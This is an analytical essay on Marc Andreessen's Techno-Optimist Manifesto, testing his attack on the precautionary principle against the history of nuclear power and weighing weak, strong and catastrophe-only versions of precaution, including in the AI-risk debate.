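# Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto and its attack on the precautionary principle

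## What the manifesto says and how it is tied to effective accelerationism

On 16 October 2023, the American investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay praising technology, markets and economic growth. Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of the company Netscape, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm has a direct stake in artificial intelligence, and in early 2024 its website had a page for its AI portfolio under the heading "The Builders".

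Andreessen names the precautionary principle as an enemy in the essay. The principle is a family of rules for guarding against serious harms that are possible but unproven. Under the weak version, uncertainty about a serious harm does not by itself justify postponing protective measures. Under the strong version, an activity may not go ahead until its proponents show that it is safe. Andreessen also names existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This risk is a central concern of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, including loss of human control.

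### The argument

By the count in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), the text runs to 5,221 words. The phrase "We believe" occurs more than a hundred times. There are no references. "In lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, offers a list of 56 "patron saints", which has Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek on it but also John Galt, a character in a novel. A creed like this is awkward to argue with line by line. Still, the lines add up to an argument, and it goes roughly like this:

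1. Growth is the source of everything good. Societies, like sharks, grow or die, and a society that stops growing turns to zero-sum thinking and infighting until it collapses.
2. Technology is the only lasting source of growth. Andreessen recognises two others, population and natural resources, but developed countries are losing people and the use of resources has "sharp limits, both real and political".
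3. Free markets direct technology best. From Hayek he takes the point that economic knowledge lies scattered among buyers and sellers, where no central planner can gather it. From the economist William Nordhaus he takes the estimate that creators of a technology keep about 2% of its value and everybody else gets the other 98%. Markets and technology together make up the techno-capital machine, a term he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land: prices fall, buyers have money left over, they want new things, entrepreneurs supply them, and the cycle starts again.
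4. The machine runs on intelligence and energy, and more of one helps to produce more of the other. Andreessen wants to "drive them both to infinity", with nuclear power supplying the energy and AI much of the intelligence.
5. AI will save lives, so slowing it down costs lives. He mentions car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. Deaths that AI would have prevented, had nobody prevented the AI, are "a form of murder".

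The murder line drew the most attention. The headline of 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* narrows the claim, since Andreessen writes of "any deceleration", whatever the cause. The claim rests on opportunity cost, the benefit lost by not doing something. Andreessen defended it a little later in an interview with the policy writer James Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. He appealed to the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen: people notice the risks of a new technology and overlook the benefits they never got. That is a fair point, but it shows only that delay does harm. Calling the delay murder requires the further premise that holding back a remedy is as bad as killing. Andreessen asserts this without argument in the interview, saying that the preventable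 deaths are "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

Andreessen also describes techno-optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says its adherents are not utopians. The day after the manifesto appeared, Meyer (2023) disputed both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto seems clearly political, since it has a long section on the evils of central planning.

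### "The Enemy"

In a section near the end titled "The Enemy", Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He writes that a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has gone on for six decades under twelve names: existential risk, sustainability, ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for companies), the Sustainable Development Goals, social responsibility, stakeholder capitalism, the precautionary principle, trust and safety (policing abuse on online platforms), tech ethics, risk management, de-growth, and the limits of growth.

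The list is odd because it puts risk management, a routine department in any bank, alongside de-growth, a programme for shrinking economies that many risk managers would be appalled by. Andreessen says all twelve rest on old ideas, "many derived from Communism", but doesn't say which ones, or how. He uses the phrase "existential risk" only here, so he never explains why he considers it an enemy. He later names only de-growth and the precautionary principle again, and gives the precautionary principle its own paragraph.

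That paragraph is four sentences long, and the claims in it are of very different kinds.

The opening claim is that the precautionary principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". Whether this is true depends on which version of the principle people would have followed. Andreessen doesn't define it in the manifesto, but he tells Pethokoukis that it is the idea that new technologies should not be allowed to exist "unless they're proven to be harmless". This is a forceful statement of the strong version. Nobody could have proved fire harmless, so the claim is at least understandable on this reading. It is much less obvious if he means the weak version.

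Next he writes that the principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power", and he calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The quoted sentence is only about the principle's purpose. It doesn't establish the effect, because the principle could have failed to stop nuclear power, or nuclear power could have stalled for unrelated reasons. Andreessen makes the claim about effect earlier, in the section on energy, where he blames unnamed "bad ideas" that "effectively outlawed fission" and warns that they will be used against nuclear fusion too.

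Andreessen then says that the principle still inflicts "enormous unnecessary suffering" but gives no example, though he gives two in the interview. The first is that millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and other biomass burned at home, which he blames on the failure to spread modern energy. The second is that patients are going without medical advances because people are trying to hold back AI.

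Andreessen's last claim is that the precautionary principle is "deeply immoral" and that "we must jettison it with extreme prejudice". This moral judgment depends on the factual claims before it, and it applies to the whole family of precautionary rules, the weak version as well as the strong one.

### The premise about AI

Andreessen counts the lives that AI would save but not the deaths it might cause. He had addressed that risk four months earlier in a 7,000-word essay. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

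In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) responds to five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the fear of misuse, which he would address with existing criminal law and AI systems built for defence. He thinks the greatest danger is a sixth one, that China will win the race for AI.

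Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", the mistake of attributing to a thing a property that nothing of its kind can have. He argues that animals fight for survival because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It therefore has no goals or wants, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. If this is right, it supplies a reason the manifesto lacks for rejecting caution about this risk. An AI that cannot turn on people of its own accord poses no existential risk of that kind, so delaying it to guard against that risk does only harm. The manifesto itself includes only an unsupported assertion of this view: "All the machines work for us."

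Andreessen also connects precaution with AI in the June essay. In his paraphrase, the people who fear extinction say that because he cannot rule out a catastrophe, everyone must adopt a "precautionary stance" that may even require violence. He has in mind proposals as extreme as airstrikes on data centres. He responds by demanding a scientific case, asking what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. The disagreement is over the burden of proof. Andreessen puts it on those who give the warning, but under any version of the precautionary principle, the absence of proof doesn't settle the matter.

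His other main argument is about who gains from regulation. Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for the two groups that supported Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists believed drink was destroying society, and the bootleggers were smugglers who made fortunes once legal sales stopped. In AI, Andreessen writes, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to restrain banks that were "too big to fail" and after which the same banks grew much larger.

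He says this happens even when the Baptists are right. The argument would therefore hold even if AI were dangerous, so it cannot show that AI is safe. Andreessen concedes that impugning motives isn't sufficient, but he goes on to class paid researchers of AI risk as bootleggers and to describe the whole concern as an apocalypse cult. His own motives can be questioned in the same way, since he invests in AI companies and closes the essay by promising that he and his firm will back as many AI engineers as they can.

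### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen writes in the manifesto, "We believe in accelerationism," which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was by then more than a year old. It is an online movement whose members want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. According to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, in a post that he admits was partly a joke. Forbes later revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns.

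Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory behind effective accelerationism in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022. They start from thermodynamics, particularly the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter with energy flowing through it rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and convert it into entropy (roughly, disorder). They write that futures in which matter has become good at this are exponentially more probable. In their account, life is matter that does this by copying itself, and intelligence speeds up the process by finding patterns that lead to resources. Companies and states are larger organisms that also compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to whichever companies and states are useful to civilisation, which makes it "a form of intelligence".

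Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. As they state it, the rate at which a population's average fitness changes is proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulators suppress variance and so slow civilisation down, and that regulators cannot predict the effects of their rules in so complex a system. They would rather let the market find the uses of a new technology. They contrast this position with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA", their term for effective altruists who oppose building artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human being's. They see the end point as a "technocapital singularity", and equate heading for it with following the "will of the universe". It is not clear how the physics leads to a duty to help the process along, and the two founders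 themselves speak of "having faith" in it.

They credit Land with seeing capitalism as a form of intelligence before they did. Land was a key member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, and Mother Jones puts him first among e/acc's academic forerunners. He treats capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and may eventually dispense with humans.

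The founders of effective accelerationism hold more varied views on risk than their slogans suggest. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports that Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero probability". Yet Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis that both he and bayeslord have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord thinks of as "reliability engineering". They object to letting fear guide AI development.

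The manifesto's list of patron saints ties it to effective accelerationism. The first two names are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, and Land appears further down. Asparouhova counts Andreessen among the technology figures who noticed the movement. Some of the manifesto's wording also echoes the movement's. Andreessen calls the market economy "a form of intelligence" and believes in "embracing variance". The wording is weaker evidence than the names, since anyone who had read Hayek might have said something similar about markets.

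Unlike the e/acc creed, Andreessen's manifesto makes no use of thermodynamics and bases its case on economics and human welfare. The two texts also differ on the purpose of the techno-capital machine, a term Andreessen takes from Land. He insists that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is". He writes that people will always be the masters of technology, and he hopes for 50 billion of them or more. Jezos and bayeslord, however, profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Some in the movement, including Jezos, call themselves post-humanists and expect that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars.

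Readers disagree about how dark the e/acc outlook is. *Where is this all heading?*, an essay on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, presents it as a view on which people may not have much choice about where technology takes them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls it a smear to say that e/acc's founders would accept an AI that killed everyone. The commenter points out that Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness in it is a worse one, and that the real dispute is over whether markets by themselves keep AI in line.

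The difference still matters for the manifesto's argument. If conscious machines replaced people, a post-humanist could count that as progress, but Andreessen could not, because the benefits he promises are human lives saved and human wants met. His argument depends on AI remaining a tool, and therefore on the category-error argument from June, in a way that Verdon's does not.

### Why Andreessen wrote it

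Pethokoukis, who had not yet found a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with, asked Andreessen why a busy investor would spend his time writing it. Andreessen answered that the founders he works with feel demoralised because journalists, officials, activists and others keep telling them that they are "bad and evil for trying". He added that he tends to write only when he has reached "a boiling point". He directed his criticism at the elites, who set policy and can stop things, but he pictured his reader as a 22-year-old finishing a degree and wondering whether to start a company. He "amped up the feeling" for that reader, and said the text would have been worth writing if it produced another dozen Elon Musks. These aims partly explain why the manifesto has no footnotes. His firm evidently still thinks it worth promoting. On 1 January 2026, a16z reissued the podcast episode about it,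 Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

Andreessen told Pethokoukis that Americans believed in progress until about the 1960s, and then precaution took hold of policy. In his account, computing escaped that caution because microchips and software were too small or too immaterial to frighten anybody. He says the "same kind of fearmongering" that once met nuclear power is now aimed at software, and he thinks giving in to it over AI would be as big a mistake as it was with nuclear power.

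## Whether the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power, and whether it did

In September 2023, a few weeks before the manifesto, Andreessen gave a fuller version of his nuclear history in the Huberman Lab podcast episode *Marc Andreessen*. He says the German Greens invented the precautionary principle in the 1970s for "one specific purpose", to shut down civilian nuclear power. In his account, they demanded proof that reactors would never melt down, which no engineer could give, and the same philosophy then stopped nuclear power in the United States and much of the rest of the world. The result, he says, was "a massive spike in use of coal".

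Andreessen is wrong about who invented the precautionary principle and why. He is closer to the truth about what the world lost by building so few reactors, though precaution contributed less to that than he thinks.

### Where the principle came from

The *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the German original of the precautionary principle, had been official policy for years when the Greens founded their party in January 1980. Willy Brandt's coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats took up the idea in its 1971 environmental programme, and the clean-air law of 1974 obliges operators of industrial plants to take precautions against harmful effects on the environment. The federal government declared it a guiding principle of environmental policy in a 1976 report, according to *Precautionary principle* (2021), a page by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. Aronson's *When I use a word .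 . . . The Precautionary Principle* traces it to German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s.

The legislators were concerned about dirty air, much of it from burning coal. In 1983 the German government used the precautionary clause of the clean-air law to make coal-fired power stations remove sulphur from their smoke. So one of the principle's first big uses raised the costs of nuclear power's main competitor.

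Andreessen may have meant the wider green movement rather than the party. That movement opposed nuclear power in the 1970s, and protesters occupied a reactor site at Wyhl in 1975. But the movement didn't write the 1971 programme, and the governments that made precaution official policy were also planning a large expansion of nuclear power.

A better argument for linking precaution with reactors starts two decades before the Greens, with West Germany's atomic law of 1959. The law required an applicant for a reactor licence to have taken the "precaution against damage" that the state of science and technology required. This put a burden on the builder from the outset. But the law also listed promoting nuclear energy among its purposes, so legislators evidently thought reactors could meet the condition.

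The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on how much proof the condition demanded in 1978, in a case about a fast breeder reactor (a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses) at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. A farmer who lived nearby had challenged the permit, and a lower court doubted that parliament had regulated such a dangerous technology in enough detail. The Constitutional Court upheld the law. It required the best possible protection according to the latest scientific knowledge, and said that authorities must refuse a licence if engineers could not yet provide the necessary protection. But it refused to require absolute certainty that no harm would occur, because the judges reasoned that this would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any licensing of technology. The court held that citizens had to accept the remaining risk once experts could rule out an accident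 for practical purposes.

Andreessen makes nearly the same objection. He says on the podcast that nobody can prove a meltdown will never happen. Germany's highest court had concluded this 45 years earlier, and for that reason it rejected the strong version of the principle for nuclear power, where he says it prevailed.

Politicians stopped the Kalkar reactor even though the court's decision had left it legal. Builders finished it in the 1980s, but the state government withheld the last permit, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991 without running the reactor. The Greens later had a large part in closing German plants, above all through the phase-out law they passed in coalition with the Social Democrats in 2002. But they can hardly be the reason new construction stopped, since Germany started building its last reactor in 1982, according to the website Energy Transition,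 a year before the party first won seats in the federal parliament.

### Nixon's thousand reactors

Andreessen's American history relies on Project Independence, which he dates in three ways. On the podcast, he says President Richard Nixon defined it in 1971 and wanted 1,000 new reactors by 1980. In the interview with Pethokoukis, he dates it to "the early '70s" and gives the same deadline. In the manifesto, he dates it to 1973 and gives a deadline of 2000.

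The manifesto gives the right year for the project, which Nixon announced on television on 7 November 1973, three weeks into the Arab oil embargo. *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)* set the goal that by 1980 the country should be able to meet its energy needs without foreign sources. Nixon spoke about thermostats, speed limits, coal and the Alaska pipeline. He also asked the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to cut the time needed to bring a nuclear plant into service from ten years to six, but he did not say how many reactors should be built.

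The figure of 1,000 probably comes from forecasts. A report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory cites the Atomic Energy Commission's estimate that the country would have at least 850 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt, so 1,000 reactors by 2000 was an ordinary official expectation. But it was a guess about what utilities would buy. Officials were soon less sure of it, and a 1975 update cut the low estimate to 625 gigawatts.

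The version with the 1980 deadline was never possible. The United States had 42 operable reactors at the end of 1973, and adding 1,000 by the end of 1980 would have meant building about 143 a year. Even Nixon's hoped-for schedule was six years per plant. Andreessen may be mixing up two announcements. Nixon did send Congress an energy message in 1971, but its nuclear goal for 1980 was a single demonstration breeder reactor.

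Andreessen also says that Nixon created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which then prevented the reactors from being built. This is half right. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, a Department of Energy history (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), records that Nixon proposed the new agency in June 1973 and that Gerald Ford signed the law in October 1974, two months after Nixon resigned. Nuclear power was already regulated, and the law's supporters wanted to separate its regulation from its promotion.

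The claim that the NRC authorised no new plant for 40 years is false. The NRC opened in January 1975, and the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 48 construction permits from 1975 to 1979 and 68 full-power operating licences from 1975 to 1996. The number of operable reactors rose from 55 at the end of 1974 to 112 in 1990.

Andreessen presumably has in mind the 33-year gap in permits to start building reactors, from 1979 to 2012. For most of that time the NRC had nothing to approve. Utilities ordered no reactors after 1978, and the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* shows the first applications for the new combined construction and operating licence arriving in 2007. One can still argue that the regulator scared applicants away by raising costs, but that claim needs evidence about costs.

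### Why utilities stopped ordering

The American collapse came early and fast, as the Energy Information Administration's counts show:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Operable reactors at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 67 |
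| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 69 |

When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down in March 1979, utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors and had already cancelled 53 orders. The accident made the slump worse, since the NRC suspended licensing until February 1980 and cancellations continued for years, but it cannot have caused the slump, which had begun four years earlier. The precautionary principle cannot have caused it under that name either, because Aronson dates the term's first appearance in English-language documents to 1982.

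The trouble with nuclear plant orders began before the NRC opened, although a defender of Andreessen could reasonably point out that orders fell from 28 to 4 in the agency's first year. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* says that utilities were already facing tougher terms from lenders and growing unsure that demand would keep rising. It also says that in 1974 regulators had cleared their backlog and issued 13 operating licences in ten months, so licensing was getting faster as the market weakened.

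Electricity demand mattered because utilities had planned for it to grow about 7% a year, which doubles consumption in a decade. After the oil shock, it grew at less than half that rate, and utilities that had ordered reactors for 1985 found they wouldn't need them.

High interest rates hurt nuclear power more than its rivals because most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity. A sum borrowed at 5% for six years grows by about a third, while one borrowed at 12% for twelve years nearly quadruples. These figures are illustrative, but rates did climb steeply in the 1970s and early 1980s, and reactors often took more than ten years to build.

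The reactors also performed worse than expected. Holl and colleagues note that by 1967 utilities were ordering units of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest plant in operation produced 255. Engineers and cost estimators were both extrapolating from much smaller plants. In 1974 American reactors produced only 48% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, compared with 88% in 2003. A plant that produces half as much electricity has to charge roughly twice as much per unit to pay off the same debt.

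Regulation also belongs on the list. In the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to weigh all of a plant's environmental effects, not only radiation. Holl and colleagues call the ruling a major factor, though not the only one, in a large licensing backlog and higher licensing costs. In the same year the commission learned that emergency cooling systems might not work as designed, and hearings on new standards dragged on for eighteen months. Some of this was obstruction by opponents, but a cooling system that may fail in an emergency is a known defect, and the case for fixing it doesn't depend on the precautionary principle.

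American regulators never asked for proof that a reactor could not melt down. The law required "adequate protection" of the public, and officials worked with estimates of probability. The best known is the Rasmussen Report, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission released in final form in 1975. The report put the worst credible accident at once in ten million years of reactor operation, which critics thought far too optimistic. Voters were not especially alarmed. In 1976, Californians voted two to one against a proposal to halt nuclear construction.

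### How much of the cost came from safety rules

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus made the broadest comparison of building costs in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. They compared "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant were built in a single night. American costs fell in the early years and then rose sharply, and were highest for reactors still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. French costs rose much more gradually, while costs fell in South Korea, which started later and repeated standard designs.

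This partly supports Andreessen. If Korean builders could cut costs with practice, the physics of fission didn't make rising American costs inevitable, and American institutions must have contributed to them. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in a published reply that overnight costs leave out interest, which delays increase, and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. The first objection doesn't help defend American regulation, since counting interest would make slow American projects look even worse. The second is more serious because the case that reactors can get cheaper with practice depends so heavily on Korea.

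Even if the Korean figures are sound, they don't clearly support the case for free markets. France and South Korea built their nuclear fleets through state-owned utilities that ordered series of similar plants under national plans, so their success is awkward for an opponent of central planning.

A 2020 study in *Joule* by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues comes closest to measuring how much regulation raised the cost of American nuclear plants. They divided each plant's cost into components, such as the containment building, and each component's cost into materials, wages and hours of work. They then traced which of these had changed and why. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the cost increase came from "soft" items such as engineering services and labour supervision. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety requirements. They also found that later plants of a given design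 tended to cost more than the first, the reverse of what usually happens in manufacturing, and that workers on recent projects installed material up to 13 times more slowly than the industry had assumed.

I would not treat 30% as a ceiling.

Rules that change halfway through a project leave crews waiting for new drawings or redoing finished work, and some of that shows up as poor productivity. But even if regulation caused half of the increase, rather than roughly a third, that would fall far short of the manifesto's claim that bad ideas "effectively outlawed fission".

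Events after 2007 also suggest that regulatory permission was not enough to get reactors built. Companies applied to build about 30 reactors, and in 2012 the NRC authorised four, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Summer's owners abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion. Most of the other applicants never started construction, with natural gas cheap and electricity demand flat.

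### The deaths from switching reactors off

Andreessen's claim that abandoning nuclear power does harm is better supported. The best evidence comes from countries that closed working plants after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011.

After the Fukushima accident, Japanese utilities replaced idle reactors with imported fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose, especially in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate how much households cut their electricity use and how many more people died in cold weather as a result. Their 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held a little over a quarter of Japan's population. The version published in the *Journal of Health Economics*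 in 2021 also found that higher electricity prices led to more deaths in very cold weather. The estimate covers only deaths caused by higher prices, not any from extra air pollution. By comparison, the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

The comparison is a little unfair to the precautionary side, because the other reactors were closed to prevent a second accident, and nobody can count the victims of an accident that didn't happen. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha addressed this problem more directly in a study of Germany, which shut about half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant data to estimate how each plant would have run had the reactors stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In the version published in the *Journal of the European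 Economic Association* in 2022, they put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier working paper had estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of nuclear accidents to think the closures worthwhile.

This strongly supports Andreessen's point about opportunity cost, and a weaker form of his claim about coal is right. Germany burned more coal than it would have with its reactors running, but there was no lasting spike. It burned much less coal in 2019 than in 2010, as wind and solar power grew.

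Both studies, though, are about closing plants that had already been built and paid for. Building a new plant costs much more than keeping one of these open, and money spent on an overpriced reactor might have cleaned the air faster in some other way. So the studies don't show how many lives the United States would have saved by building the reactors it cancelled. They are also stronger evidence against careless precaution than against precaution itself. The weak version of the principle allows a government to act on an uncertain danger, but a government that ignores the known dangers of the alternative is applying it badly. Umweltbundesamt says that the state's response must be proportionate, and lists measures that range from gathering information to bans.

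### What happens when the rules loosen

When asked on the podcast whether elites would change their minds about nuclear power, Andreessen said, "Not a chance," and advised investing in coal. Less than a year later, the US Senate passed the ADVANCE Act by 88 votes to 2, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. The act lowers fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors. It also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy to society.

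President Trump went further in May 2025 with a set of executive orders, one of which gives the NRC an 18-month deadline to decide on applications to build and operate new reactors. Its preamble makes much the same historical argument as Andreessen. It says that 133 of the reactors the government had authorised by 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorised since then have entered service. The goal is to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

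The same order directs the NRC to reconsider its approach to radiation doses, which really is precautionary. American rules are based on the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Because the model treats no dose as harmless, operators must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limits. At very low doses, any extra cancers would be too few for researchers to detect among all the others, so the rule guards against an unproven harm. Critics say that it has no natural stopping point, since a plant that becomes cheaper to run can always afford a little more shielding. Defenders answer that the model fits the evidence at higher doses and that nobody has established a safe threshold. The radiation rules would give Andreessen a much better example of precaution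 in American nuclear power than the Greens do.

Regulators have already worked faster under the reforms. In December 2025, months ahead of the original schedule, the NRC finished its safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. That is evidence that some of the old delay was avoidable. It is little evidence about cost, because a large reactor takes years to build and none begun under the 2025 orders could be finished by the end of 2026. The best test will be the final cost of the second and third plants of each new design. If those costs are close to the estimates, Andreessen's case against the regulators will be much stronger than it is now. If the plants are licensed quickly but still run far over budget, as Vogtle did, most of the blame would fall on construction.

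## Whether precaution would forbid all progress, and what AI safety writers reply

Andreessen claims that the precautionary principle would have stopped nearly all progress since fire. That claim doesn't depend on what happened to nuclear reactors, and it is better tested against the principle's two best-known statements, one weak and one strong.

### The weak version and the strong one

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, at a 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. The principle bans no technology. Early humans who followed a rule like this could still have used fire, but they would have kept it away from dry bedding and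 had somebody watch it at night.

The usual example of the strong version is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998. They wanted the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof. Even this is milder than Andreessen's paraphrase, because they didn't specify how much proof the proponent must provide, and they asked for all the alternatives to be examined, including no action. His charge holds only if the proponent must prove that a technology is harmless, a requirement that would have ruled out even the ladder.

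Precaution doesn't seem to have stopped all progress since 1992, when the European Union put the principle into its founding treaty. Germany, where the principle comes from, went on to subsidise solar panels generously. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2023) calls solar power the biggest single example in favour of techno-optimism, and faults Andreessen for missing it. By his figures, the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as the combined capacity of all existing nuclear plants.

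Too little caution has also done damage. In 1925 American physicians warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. The industry's chief medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, wanted proof of harm before any restriction, and officials let sales resume. The United States began to phase out the lead only in the 1970s. Principle 15 would have justified looking harder at the alternatives, and engineers already knew that ethanol worked.

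The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a better argument than Andreessen against the strong version of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier essays, he argues that it contradicts itself, because a ban may also cause harm that nobody can rule out. A country that bans reactors may burn more coal, and a regulator who holds back a drug may leave patients to die. A rule against every step that might do serious harm would forbid both the activity and the ban on it, so in Sunstein's words it "leads in no directions at all". People believe it guides them only because they look at one of the risks, usually the newer or more vivid one.

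Sunstein's argument is close to Andreessen's point about the seen and the unseen, but it doesn't support his conclusion. A rule that gives no guidance cannot by itself have stopped nuclear power. If Sunstein is right, the trouble arose because people applied precaution to nuclear reactors and forgot to apply it to coal. The remedy is to compare the risks on both sides, which the weak version of the principle allows and Sunstein accepts.

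### Rules for catastrophes only

Some philosophers and risk theorists keep a demanding rule but restrict it to the worst cases. Stephen Gardiner does this in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is unworkable as a general rule, because nobody who followed it would cross a road. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet three conditions taken from the philosopher John Rawls. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and be unable to accept the possible outcomes of the other options. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

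Nuclear power fits these conditions badly, because engineers had some probabilities, even if unreliable ones, and the alternative was often coal. Much of the argument about AI concerns the second condition. A healthy 30-year-old might care little about what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could add to a comfortable life, but someone dying of pancreatic cancer would probably care a great deal.

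Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They keep the burden of proof on the proponent and require near-certainty of safety, but only for "ruin", losses from which nobody recovers, such as extinction. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in ten thousand, a single exposure looks reasonable, but the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 exposures and over 99% after 50,000. They also argue that harm lasting forever is infinite, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit.

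They exclude nuclear power from the rule because its harm is "comparatively limited and better characterized". Even their principle, which would have governments avoid some risks at all costs, therefore leaves reactors to ordinary risk management.

The repetition argument is sound for risks that people take repeatedly. It is weaker against a single gamble, though each more powerful AI model could count as a new exposure. The argument from infinite harm can rule out every option. If going without advanced AI leaves some chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic that the AI could have stopped, then both choices risk infinite harm, and precaution again leads to the paralysis Sunstein describes. Much also depends on who decides what counts as ruin. Taleb and colleagues meant their rule for extreme cases but first applied it to a fairly ordinary technology, genetically modified crops, which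 they want severely limited. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that the modified foods on sale were riskier than conventional ones.

### Critics who like nuclear power

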